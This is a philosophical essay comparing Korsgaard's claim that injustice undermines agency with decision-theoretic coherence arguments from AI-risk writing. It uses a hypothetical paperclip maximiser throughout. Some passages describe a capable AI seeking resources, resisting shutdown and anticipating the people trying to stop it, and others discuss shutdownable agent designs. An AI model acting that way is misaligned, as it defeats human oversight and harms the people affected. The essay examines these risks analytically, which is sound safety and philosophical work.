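Socrates told Thrasymachus that completely unjust people are incapable of effective action. He might have been making a claim about authorship, that what unjust people's bodies bring about is no more their own doing than breaking a vase during a seizure would be. He might instead have been making a claim about competence, that injustice makes people worse at getting what they want. Or he might have been making a claim about defect, that unjust people fall short of a standard that applies to them simply because they act, whether or not they care about it.

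Korsgaard makes all three claims and often supports them with the same examples. But the claims are independent of one another, and only the one about competence would be a reason to expect an amoral superintelligence to make fewer paperclips.

### How the claims come apart

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagined a creature whose happiness nature had left entirely to instinct. Instinct would select both its ends and the means to them, and if the creature also had the faculty of reason, it could use it only to admire this arrangement. Kant thought the creature would reach happiness far more reliably than people do by reasoning. The creature decides nothing, so it isn't the author of its success the way a person is the author of a plan. Yet it is highly competent, and it doesn't fall short of any standard, since nothing in its nature requires it to deliberate.

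An agent can also lack only competence. A horse dealer cheats every customer. He plans each fraud himself, so he is its author, and we can grant for now that nothing in the idea of action rules out fraud. But he sells fewer horses every year because people hear that he cheats.

Another dealer lies only once, telling a buyer from far away that a lame horse is sound. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and by that standard his assertion is defective. He can't deny that he was trying to assert something, because the lie works only if the buyer takes it as an assertion. But the lie is entirely his own doing, and he sells the horse.

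We therefore need a further argument to infer one of these failings from another. Even if amoral agents were defective, for example, we would still have to ask whether they were like the dealer who lost his customers or the one who made his sale.

### Where Korsgaard's statements belong

Korsgaard's most extreme statement, in her 1999 article, is that the unjust person cannot accomplish anything because he cannot act at all, although she softens this by allowing for degrees of unity. She grants that the forces inside him can still operate, so she is denying only that he is the author of what they do. A theft harms the victim about as much whether we attribute it to the burglar or to the burglar's greed.

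The story of Jeremy, the student who wasted his evening, is about competence. Korsgaard grants that another person who lived by whim might have better luck, so the story shows only that Jeremy's way of life is unreliable, not that he cannot act.

Korsgaard uses houses to illustrate her sense of "defective", which has little to do with harm. A large mansion might block the whole neighbourhood's view of the lake, which is bad for the neighbours but doesn't make it a bad house. Korsgaard says that the mansion fails only an external standard. She reserves the word "defective" for failures that prevent a house from doing what houses are for, such as a leaking roof. A thick-skinned builder can ignore the neighbours but not the leak, because anyone trying to build a house is trying to keep the rain out. According to Garnett, Korsgaard thinks that anyone trying to act is, in the same way, trying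 to conform to the principles of practical reason.

Korsgaard wants to show that injustice is like the leak. Most of us would probably compare it to the blocked view, since murder seems wrong because of what it does to the victim. If injustice is like the blocked view, there is no reason to expect a wicked agent to work badly, just as a mansion that blocks the view can be solidly built, and will block it for longer if it is.

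In *How We Can Be Free* (*Belgrade Philosophical Annual*, accepted February 2025), Korsgaard separates authorship from effectiveness more clearly. We make our actions effective by following the hypothetical imperative, and without effective actions we would not cause anything. When we act on a principle we have chosen autonomously, we make both the effects and the causing our own. She adds that it "remained for Kant to prove" that the principles we ought to take as laws are the ones we would take to be laws for anyone in our circumstances. This claim links autonomy to morality. If it holds, she says, morality and effectiveness are "the perfections of rational action".

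On this account, an amoral agent acts effectively if it takes suitable means to its ends. If it also acts on a principle it has chosen for itself, it is autonomous at least in what Korsgaard calls a formal sense. Morality is needed only if autonomy requires it. Even if someone proves that it does, an amoral paperclip maximiser could still produce just as many paperclips, although they would not count as its own effects.

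Korsgaard indicates how she thinks a wicked choice fails to be fully one's own. According to Kant's later work, good and evil people both care about morality and about their own satisfaction, but they differ in which they make the condition of the other. She holds that nobody can autonomously will a principle that puts self-love before morality, so a choice to act on one must be partly the effect of outside influences. This again concerns where a choice comes from. A soldier who never questions an order may be acting largely under someone else's influence and still be effective at holding a bridge.

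A remark by Korsgaard in the same article complicates the division. She thinks that the requirement to take the means to an end applies only if both the end and the means are at least morally permissible. On her view, a man who intends to poison his uncle therefore has no genuine reason to buy arsenic. If an action is effective only when it meets this requirement, the poisoning isn't effective even if the uncle dies. Korsgaard can use the word this way, but then an ineffective agent may be as dangerous as an effective one.

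### Kant's villains and devils

Kant himself did not think that wickedness makes people ineffective. In the *Groundwork*, he says that understanding, wit, courage, resolve and persistence can become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good. He says the same of self-control and calm reflection, which ancient philosophers had praised without reservation. He writes that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes him "far more dangerous", as well as more abominable in our eyes. This is nearly the reverse of what Socrates told Thrasymachus. Kant treats self-control as a tool that serves good and bad ends equally well, whereas a follower of Socrates could say that the villain's self-control is a remnant of justice.

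Kant also separates goodness from success in the opposite case, where someone with a good will lacks all resources or has such bad luck that her greatest efforts achieve nothing. He says her will would still shine like a jewel. He requires her to summon every means within her control rather than merely wish, so she fully meets the hypothetical imperative. Meeting that imperative is therefore not the same as being competent, because an agent can do everything it requires and still fail.

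In his essay on perpetual peace, Kant extends the point from individuals to groups. He says that even a nation of devils could found a state, provided they were intelligent. The devils need general laws for their own preservation, though each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. Under a good constitution, their selfish inclinations check one another, so they have to be good citizens and behave in public as if they had no evil intentions, even though they are not good people.

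Socrates said that a gang of thieves could accomplish something together only if its members had some justice in them. Kant's devils, by contrast, cooperate through laws and penalties. We could call this arrangement a kind of justice, but it belongs to their institutions, not to any devil's soul.

This matters to Korsgaard because she models the unified soul on a well-governed state. In *Self-Constitution* she explains that in Kant's ideal republic the law rules, rather than any particular person, so the people govern themselves through constitutional forms. If devils could run such a state, a well-ordered whole does not need well-meaning parts. A person's greed, vanity and fear might similarly balance one another. Korsgaard can answer that balancing the parts is not enough, since reason must rule for the good of the whole soul. But that soul is still only one agent, and its good need not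 include anyone else's.

### The most rational being in the world

Kant most directly describes an amoral and capable agent in a footnote to his book on religion, which Korsgaard quotes. He says that the most rational being in the world might still need incentives from the objects of its inclinations to choose anything. It might reason in the most rational way about how to get the greatest sum of these objects without ever suspecting that the moral law exists. He adds that if that law were not given to us from within, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it or win us over to it.

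Kant's view here is close to Bostrom's, which is that skill at means-ends reasoning is compatible with almost any final goal. Kant's claim is narrower, because the being he imagines wants only to satisfy its inclinations. But he also thinks a being could reason excellently about means and still be entirely amoral.

Korsgaard thinks the footnote rests on a mistake about the hypothetical imperative. Kant assumed that our desires motivate us to take the means to our ends. A man exercises, for instance, because he wants to be healthy. Since no desire lies behind a moral requirement, Kant thought that its power to move us needed a special explanation. He could therefore imagine a being moved by the hypothetical imperative alone.

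Korsgaard replies that wanting health may cause the man to want to exercise, but it doesn't *require* him to exercise. He may want to be healthy but decide that it isn't worth the trouble, in which case he makes no mistake by not exercising. The requirement arises only once he wills to be healthy, because to will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and therefore to use the means to it. The same requirement would arise if he had no desire for health but had a duty to look after himself. The general principle that we must take the means to the ends we will is not itself hypothetical, because it applies to every rational being, whatever that being wants.

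Korsgaard concludes that the hypothetical and categorical imperatives have the same standing. Both arise because willing is a way of being a cause, and being a cause requires a law as well as means. Any doubt about whether a principle of reason can move us therefore applies to both.

She finds a related confusion in Kant's claim that we "have" happiness as an end by natural necessity. If he means that we want happiness, no requirement follows, and if he means that we will it, he contradicts his view that we are free to choose our ends. On Kant's considered view, as she reads it, every end we will rests on some principle, whether of duty, prudence or self-love. So the being in the footnote needs a principle, not just an inclination, before it can make the greatest sum of satisfaction its end.

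This criticism of Kant's theory of motivation seems right. A being that really wills an end does more than follow its strongest desire. But the being in the footnote already has a principle, which is to get as much as possible of what it is inclined to want. Whether it must ever arrive at the moral law depends on the link between autonomy and morality, which Korsgaard says Kant still had to prove. Without that proof, Kant's most rational being can take the means to its ends, act on a principle it has adopted, and remain as ignorant of morality as he described it.

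### Agents and shmagents

If someone did supply the missing proof, amoral agents would be defective by a standard that comes with acting. The philosopher David Enoch has asked why this should trouble them, a challenge Ferrero (2009) examines in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever aim is constitutive of agency. When a philosopher tells the shmagent that it cannot act without aiming to constitute itself, it answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", and is perfectly happy to perform "shmactions".

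Enoch compares agency to chess. Someone who keeps moving her knight along the diagonals isn't playing chess, but this matters only if she has a reason to play, and the rules don't provide one. He argues that the standards of agency similarly bind only those who have a reason to be agents. If so, constitutivism cannot explain the ultimate source of morality's authority, because the reason to be an agent would have to come from something other than those standards.

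Ferrero answers that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Every game or practice falls within it. People are acting when they play chess, and also when they get up from the board and wonder what to do next. Reflection doesn't take them outside agency either. A player can consider whether to continue with chess without playing it, but she can only consider whether to remain an agent by weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Ferrero credits the philosopher David Velleman with some of the clearest statements of this point.

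People can stop being agents, as they do when they fall asleep or take their own lives. But a person who deliberates about suicide is exercising her agency, and must keep exercising it until she has carried out her decision. Enoch suggests that someone might take part in agency only under protest, as a prisoner might play chess at gunpoint without caring who wins. Ferrero replies that the prisoner is only pretending to play chess, but that nobody can merely pretend to act, because pretending is itself something an agent does.

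If the shmagent is asking for a reason, it is already exercising agency. If it is indifferent to reasons, it isn't asking for anything, and its words have no more philosophical importance than a trained parrot's. Ferrero admits that this argument disarms the sceptic without refuting him, and that it doesn't guarantee we have a reason to be agents. It only shows that the question of whether we have one has to come up within agency.

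This is a convincing reply to an objector who wants to argue from outside the practice of giving reasons, but it defends very little of Korsgaard's theory. Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. A swindler has this capacity, and may be unusually good at giving reasons. Ferrero does not try to derive any particular moral requirement from this capacity.

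He also distinguishes the concept of agency, which he thinks we cannot do without, from competing conceptions of what agency consists in. Korsgaard thinks it consists in self-constitution, while Velleman thinks it consists in self-understanding. An amoral agent can therefore say that it acts and cares about acting well, but that Korsgaard is wrong about what acting well involves. Ferrero notes that a shmagent who meant only this would be rejecting one conception of agency, not constitutivism itself. Pointing out that agency is inescapable doesn't answer this version of the challenge, because the amoral agent already accepts that it is an agent.

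Even other opponents of Enoch doubt that agency's standard has authority because it is inescapable. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of his objection, and that both sides have misunderstood where the standard's authority comes from. It is odd to respect a standard merely because we cannot avoid it. Ferrero would say that agency does not hold us by force, and that even our doubts about it are exercises of it. That is true, but it shows only that we cannot do without standards for weighing reasons. It does not show that these standards include any concern for other people, which Korsgaard's argument was supposed to establish.

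### A machine that is not an agent

A defender of Korsgaard might accept all this but deny that the paperclip maximiser is an agent, on the grounds that it does not constitute itself or respond to reasons and so is more like a force of nature. Ferrero's remarks on shmagents seem to suggest that such a thing would not achieve much. He says that a being truly indifferent to the standards of agency would look like an agent for any length of time only in extraordinary circumstances, and he finds it puzzling that Enoch expects shmactions to resemble actions so closely.

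If engineers designed a machine to find the means to an end and take them, its behaviour would look like action because of that design. The same resemblance in a parrot or a weather pattern would be an astonishing coincidence. Just as a calculator can do arithmetic without caring about it, the machine would not have to care about being an agent.

Korsgaard describes something similar in humans. She thinks we cannot know by introspection that we are rationally active, because all we experience is one thought following another. Some other cause could be making our thoughts, and the movements that result from them, follow a rational sequence. She imagines a woman who knows that a device in her brain will determine everything she thinks today. The woman decides to spend the morning working, then realises the device must have made her decide this. She rebels and decides to go shopping, then realises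 the device must have made her decide that too. To do anything at all, she has to ignore the device and make up her mind as though she were free.

Korsgaard concludes that we have to regard ourselves as active, whatever our theoretical doubts. This seems correct for a woman who has to decide what to do while a device directs her thoughts. But her employer needs only the work done, and it will get done if those thoughts lead sensibly from the task to its completion, whether or not she is their author. A machine might go through a similar series of thoughts without any self to whom the results belong.

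Calling the maximiser a force of nature would therefore not make it any less dangerous. If anything, the phrase understates the danger. Floodwater will pour through a gap in a levee, but it doesn't look for gaps, wait until the guards have gone home or buy up the sandbags beforehand. The maximiser could do the equivalent of these things, because it chooses each step by predicting the results. People who wanted to stop it would have to anticipate its moves as they would a general's, even if they were sure that no agent was behind those moves.

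Whether we describe the machine as an agent would matter for other purposes. We don't blame a flood, and if the machine is not the author of what it does, its makers may have to answer for the damage. If it cannot treat anything as a reason, telling it what it owes us would also be useless.

If Korsgaard denies that the maximiser is an agent, she can't also call it a defective one, because the standards of agency apply only to agents. To call it defective, she must accept that it is an agent, and therefore that it meets those standards to some degree and that what it does is to some degree its own.

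## Coherence arguments: consistency without particular goals

Many writers on AI risk have used a coherence argument to predict how a system such as a paperclip maximiser would behave, whether or not we call it an agent. The argument holds that a capable system will have consistent preferences because inconsistent ones would make it work against itself. This resembles Korsgaard's claim that a divided agent undermines its own actions. But coherence arguments require only that an agent's preferences be consistent, and put almost no limit on what it can want.

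### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known account of consistent preferences in 1944. Their theory concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to outcomes with known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with only one possible outcome. We write A ≽ B if the agent finds A at least as good as B. If B ≽ A also holds, the agent is indifferent between them. Otherwise the agent strictly prefers A, which we write as A ≻ B. We write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The theory has four axioms.

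1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. A high enough chance of the best option is better than being sure of the middle one, and a low enough chance is worse.
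4. Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of a third option to both sides doesn't change which side the agent prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. This means we can give every outcome O a number u(O), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To calculate a lottery's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results: EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

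The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive utilities from preferences. Suppose a woman would rather have a holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok. If this happens at 3/4, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If we instead gave Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have 4. These numbers describe only her preferences, not how much pleasure she gets, and she can choose as the theorem describes without calculating anything.

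People often break the axioms without feeling that they have made a mistake. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example with a hundred tickets, one of which is drawn. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the other 66. Many take the certain money. They then face the same choice, except that the last 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many now prefer the chance of $2,500. This combination violates the independence axiom, because the only tickets that changed pay the same under both options.

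### The money pump

The usual defence of Transitivity is that agents who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one coin to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 coins. It pays one coin to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves it with A and 97 coins. If its preferences never change, it will have one coin left after 33 rounds of these swaps.

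An agent with circular preferences can lose out even when nobody is trying to cheat it. Omohundro's example, which Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), is someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

A paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem. Suppose it can build a factory on one of three sites. The riverside site would produce 900 tonnes of paperclips a year and poison 1,000 people. The hill site would produce 500 tonnes and poison 10 people, and the desert site would produce 100 tonnes and poison nobody. The maximiser's utility is the number of tonnes, so it prefers the riverside to the hill and the hill to the desert. A benevolent agent, whose utility falls by 1 for each person poisoned, ranks the sites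 in the opposite order.

The two agents also judge risks differently. If a coin toss decides between the riverside and the desert, the maximiser expects an average of 500 tonnes, so it values the toss and the hill equally. The benevolent agent expects an average of 500 people to be poisoned, so it much prefers the hill, where 10 people would be poisoned.

Both agents satisfy all four axioms, since each ranks every lottery by its average score. The money pump does not work on them either, because each pays for a swap only if the swap raises its score, and a series of such swaps cannot lead back to where the agent started.

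Yudkowsky illustrates how little this requires with Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He could pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 for hygiene training that saves about a hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant and refuses the training, he could have saved more lives with less money. He has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he hates the idea, apart from complications that arise when an option costs more than he has left. But Yudkowsky points out that logic alone does not require Robert to want to save as many people as possible. He could value one child as much as five grandparents and still be consistent. An administrator who wanted as many patients as possible to die would also need a consistent price.

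### From consistency to dangerous machines

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) traces the use of this reasoning in AI safety to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid "vulnerabilities". Yudkowsky and others later developed the idea. Thornley reconstructs the argument as having two premises. The first is that coherence theorems show that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to adopt dominated strategies, which leave them worse off in some respect they care about and better off in none. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not adopt dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to describe such agents as maximising expected utility.

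Writers who use coherence arguments often suggest that coherent agents will seek resources and resist being shut down. Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he thinks that if people cannot see a powerful machine working against its own goals, it will look coherent to them, even if it makes subtler mistakes.

This fits Bostrom's picture, in which agents with almost any final goal will find many of the same means useful. Gallow uses decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to test how far this holds, and finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance and those that preserve their own desires. Moral and immoral agents can both have these tendencies.

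Coherence arguments therefore link competence with a kind of unity, as Socrates did. But this unity is just a consistent ranking of outcomes, so the paperclip maximiser achieves it easily. A machine can be dangerous without being internally divided, and making it less divided might make it more dangerous.

### Gaps in a ranking

Thornley objects that none of the theorems people cite supports the first premise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to utility functions, not to sure losses. Some other results do concern losses, but they either restrict an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences, or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they rest on further assumptions that could be false.

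Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose a man has no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album. If he were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make him prefer the egg. But he may still have no preference, because a dollar is too little to decide between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Anyone with such a gap violates Completeness, and no utility function can describe their preferences.

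A dealer might try to exploit the gap. He offers the man the album in exchange for the egg, and the man accepts, since he doesn't prefer the egg. The dealer then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The man might accept this too, because he doesn't prefer the album to having the egg and one dollar less. He would then have the egg he started with and have lost a dollar.

But his preferences don't force him to make the second trade. Thornley suggests that he never choose anything worse than an option he has already turned down. He gave up the egg, so he refuses to pay a dollar to get it back. This rule never requires him to act against his preferences, provided that his strict preferences are transitive and he can foresee the offers. It also protects him from every money pump of this kind.

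A commenter on Thornley's post replied that some coherence theorems do exist, and proved one. If an agent has a definite price for every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The objection to circular preferences therefore still holds, but it supports a weaker conclusion than many writers on AI risk have drawn.

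In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) disagreed with Thornley and held that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth had once defended an agent with such preferences, which prefers whichever pizza it already has and so refuses to trade anchovies for mushrooms or the reverse, but he changed his mind.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answered with a rule for choosing among plans and a proof that agents who follow it avoid sure losses, even when they are uncertain about the future. He also considered the worry that such an agent would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences and end up acting as if they were complete. He imagined a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean that it preferred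 the hay all along. Petersen also proved that agents who meet choices they had not anticipated will never come to rank some options, however many choices they face.

Petersen's work supports Thornley's proposal for an agent that has preferential gaps and would willingly shut down when someone pressed a button. If capable agents can keep such gaps, competence alone will not make them adopt a single ranking that puts staying on above being shut down.

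It also affects Korsgaard's claim that agents have to unify themselves. The man with the egg has no overall ranking, but he protects himself by remembering what he gave up and standing by that choice. His rule resembles one of Bratman's policies, such as the driver's policy of staying on the freeway she picked. An agent may therefore need some unity in its conduct over time without needing a principle that settles every conflict among its values. The man's rule also has no moral content, and would work equally well for a thief who had no preference between two stolen paintings.

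Philosophers disagree about how an agent with incomplete preferences should choose when there is risk. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. However the coin lands, the man has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so it may seem reasonable for him to take either. But both boxes give him an even chance of each object, and the first adds a dollar, which he prefers to the same object without it. Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that he must prefer the first box. If they are right, a consistent agent with incomplete preferences must do more than avoid sure losses, but the added requirement still concerns only its chances of getting what it prefers.

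### Any behaviour could be consistent

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raises a more basic objection, which Katja Grace (2021) describes and then replies to in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if we give it a utility of 1 whenever it does exactly what it in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. Any other behaviour would fit some utility function in the same way, so we cannot predict what a machine will do, let alone conclude that it will be dangerous, just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

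The same trick works on the money pump. In one of Grace's examples, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but they got the visit to Paris they wanted. Similarly, the agent that swapped A for C, C for B and B for A may have liked making the trades.

Grace thinks the objection proves less than it seems to, because coherence arguments only need to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, not rule any out. She also argues that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent. She asks us to picture two parked cars, one with a couple chatting happily and the other with a couple who can't agree whether to drive to a mountain or to the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple has settled the argument.

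Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the program simply wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses. This reason wouldn't apply if the program was designed to want exactly this sequence of purchases.

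Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. Agents might correct themselves, designers or selection processes might make them more consistent, and consistent agents might outcompete inconsistent ones. She thinks agents that become more consistent will tend to resemble their earlier selves but have fewer internal conflicts. If a creature at first values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire.

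She cautions that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it have evidently not made humans coherent. It may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. Still, it seems reasonable to expect some pressure on any system that people build to get results, because a system that wastes resources achieves less.

If Grace is right, pressure toward coherence acts on inconsistencies and mostly leaves goals as they were. Suppose a machine wants paperclips but also has some scruples. It destroys one village for ten tonnes of steel, then spares another that would have yielded twenty. It could have got more steel by destroying only the second village. To be consistent, it has to trade villages for steel at a steady rate. It might decide that no amount of steel is worth a village, or that villages don't count at all. Either decision would end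 the waste, and coherence gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Broome on which differences can matter

Shah's objection depends on describing outcomes in great detail. John Broome had already argued that the freedom to do this threatens the idea of consistency itself. In his 1993 chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?*, he discusses Humeans, who follow David Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational on its own, however strange. Hume's example was preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Moderate Humeans add that *combinations* of preferences can be irrational, for instance when they are not transitive, while extreme Humeans reject even this limit.

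Most people who write about coherence in AI accept something like the moderate position, since they allow a machine any goal as long as its preferences are consistent. Broome argues that this position is unstable. Mamou (2018) reconstructs and criticises his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

We sometimes have to redescribe outcomes to understand a choice. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Offered a big apple and a small one, he politely takes the small one. His preferences seem to run in a circle. But taking the big apple is rude when it leaves the host a small one, and not when it leaves the host an orange. Once we count taking it rudely and taking it without rudeness as different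 outcomes, his preferences are consistent.

Broome's main example is a man called Maurice, who chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over a mountaineering trip, and mountaineering over staying at home. These preferences look like another circle. Maurice replies that staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing to go to Rome, because only the former would make him look like a coward. That makes four outcomes instead of three, and he can rank them without a circle, from best to worst: staying at home after refusing Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering.

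If Maurice can always do this, nobody can ever violate Transitivity, because we could excuse any circle of preferences by treating an option as a new outcome whenever it appears beside a different alternative. Broome concludes that Transitivity has force only if some differences between outcomes cannot rationally matter. We could say that two outcomes are the same unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could count them as different outcomes but require people to be indifferent between them when the difference cannot rationally matter. Both solutions restrict what people may rationally prefer, and a moderate Humean rejects such restrictions. Broome thinks the moderate Humean must therefore either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

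Broome's objection may help Korsgaard more than any of the others. If he is right, consistency requires limits on the content of preferences, so people who say that an intelligent machine must be consistent can't also say that reason allows it to want absolutely anything.

Korsgaard's own argument has a similar difficulty, because she lets a maxim be as detailed as we like. If any difference between two cases can be relevant, nobody ever has to treat them alike. The woman at the bakery could adopt one maxim for a queue on the third of May and another for a queue on the fourth. Willing a maxim universally constrains her only if some differences cannot justify treating cases differently.

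### Whether the limits have to be moral

Philosophers have tried to avoid Broome's conclusion by letting agents set the limits themselves. As Mamou reports, James Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares which alternative he turned down. If he didn't notice that his choices ran in a circle, or noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. As a test, Dreier also proposes asking Maurice whether he prefers being at home after refusing Rome to being on a mountain. Maurice could never face this choice, but such a preference would show that the two ways of staying at home differ for him.

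Mamou doubts that the test works. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing more than staying at home and loves Rome more than skiing, but she becomes homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, the outcomes involving Rome need separate descriptions. She may fail Dreier's test even though her choices make good sense. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes we have already described what matters to the agent, so we need a separate theory to determine when that description is correct.

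These difficulties do not arise for the paperclip maximiser, because it cares only about how many paperclips there will be. We can describe its outcomes by that number alone. Two futures with equal numbers of paperclips are equally good for it, whatever it turned down on the way. Its own goal determines which differences matter, so if it paid to go round in a circle, it could not use Maurice's excuse. Transitivity therefore fully constrains its preferences, without any outside rule about what it may prefer.

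Even if Broome is right that reason itself imposes the limits, they may not rule out much. To give Transitivity some force, they might forbid an agent to care about an outcome's label or about which rejected alternative was available alongside it. They might also rule out indifference to future Tuesdays. An agent could obey all of these limits and still turn people into paperclips.

We could adopt a moral limit, on which the difference between my pain and yours cannot make it rational to prefer that you suffer. This would rule out egoism and, with a few additions, require equal concern for everyone. But Transitivity can constrain preferences without this limit. An egoist who distinguishes his own pain from other people's can still have circular preferences, for instance if he prefers a headache to a toothache, a toothache to a cold, and a cold to a headache. We need some limits because consistency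 would otherwise rule nothing out, but those limits don't have to give other people's interests any weight.

Broome's argument therefore leaves room for the moralists' conclusion but doesn't establish it. If some preferences are irrational in themselves, preferring paperclips to people might be one of them. But somebody would have to show this separately, and the claim would be about what is worth wanting, much like Parfit's claim about the man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. Violating such a limit on rational preferences would not leave a machine with fewer paperclips.

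### Consistent at every moment

The four axioms concern an agent's preferences at one time and don't require it to want the same things tomorrow. Jeremy, who acts on whichever desire comes next, could therefore satisfy all four axioms at every moment and still end up worse off.

Suppose one afternoon he wants to see a play more than anything else, and buys a ticket for $10. At six o'clock he would rather have a quiet evening, so he sells the ticket to a friend for $6. By seven he wants to see the play again and buys another ticket for $10. At each of these times he has a complete and transitive ranking, and he chooses the option he ranks highest. But he has spent $14 on a seat he could have had for $10. He lost money because his desires changed, as the agent with 100 coins did because its preferences were circular.

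At every point in the day, Jeremy would have preferred to keep his $4. At seven o'clock, he has nothing to show for the loss except an hour in which he expected a quiet evening. He could say that he got what he wanted each time, and that a ticket at six o'clock is not the same thing as a ticket at seven. To explain what still went wrong, we need a standard for how a person's preferences should fit together over time, and the axioms do not provide one.

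Korsgaard has the advantage here, because unity over time is central to her account. She can say that at six Jeremy gives no weight to the reasons he had in the afternoon. But he could solve the problem without public reasons or the moral law, either by adopting a policy of keeping tickets he has bought or by being obsessed with the theatre.

### The two arguments side by side

Korsgaard and the writers on coherence agree that an agent has to bring its conflicting tendencies into order, but they disagree about almost everything else.

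| | Korsgaard | Coherence arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What is unified | A person's inclinations and her successive selves, under a law she gives herself | An agent's preferences, in a single ranking of lotteries |
| Penalty for failure | She is less fully the author of what she does | It can lose things it wants and get nothing in return |
| What content follows | The moral law, with concern for all rational beings | No particular goal; at most, indifference to some differences between outcomes |
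| Weakest step | From consistency to reasons that everyone shares | From the fact that inconsistency can be costly to the claim that capable agents will be consistent |

The different penalties for failing each standard explain much of the difference in what the standards require. Any agent that wants something has a reason not to waste what it needs to get it, so the coherence argument gives even a paperclip maximiser a reason to be coherent. Because that reason depends on the agent's own goal, the argument can't be used to criticise the goal. Korsgaard's penalty, being a poor author of one's actions, could come with a much more demanding standard, but an agent that cares only about paperclips may not mind it.

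A group can also have one kind of unity without the other. Suppose a town council has three members and enough money for only one project, which could be a park, a bridge or a school. The first member's order of preference is park, bridge, school. The second's is bridge, school, park, and the third's is school, park, bridge. Each member is consistent, and they decide everything by majority vote. They choose the park over the bridge, the bridge over the school, and the school over the park, each time by two to one.

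The council faithfully follows its constitution, so on Korsgaard's account each vote is an act of the whole council. Yet it could keep paying an architect to draw up plans for one project after another and never build anything. The members could get out of the circle by agreeing on a voting order beforehand, or by bargaining until they find a plan they can all accept. They could also let one member decide everything, which Plato would have called tyranny. The council's preferences would then be as consistent as that member's.

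## Ways amorality might defeat a capable agent

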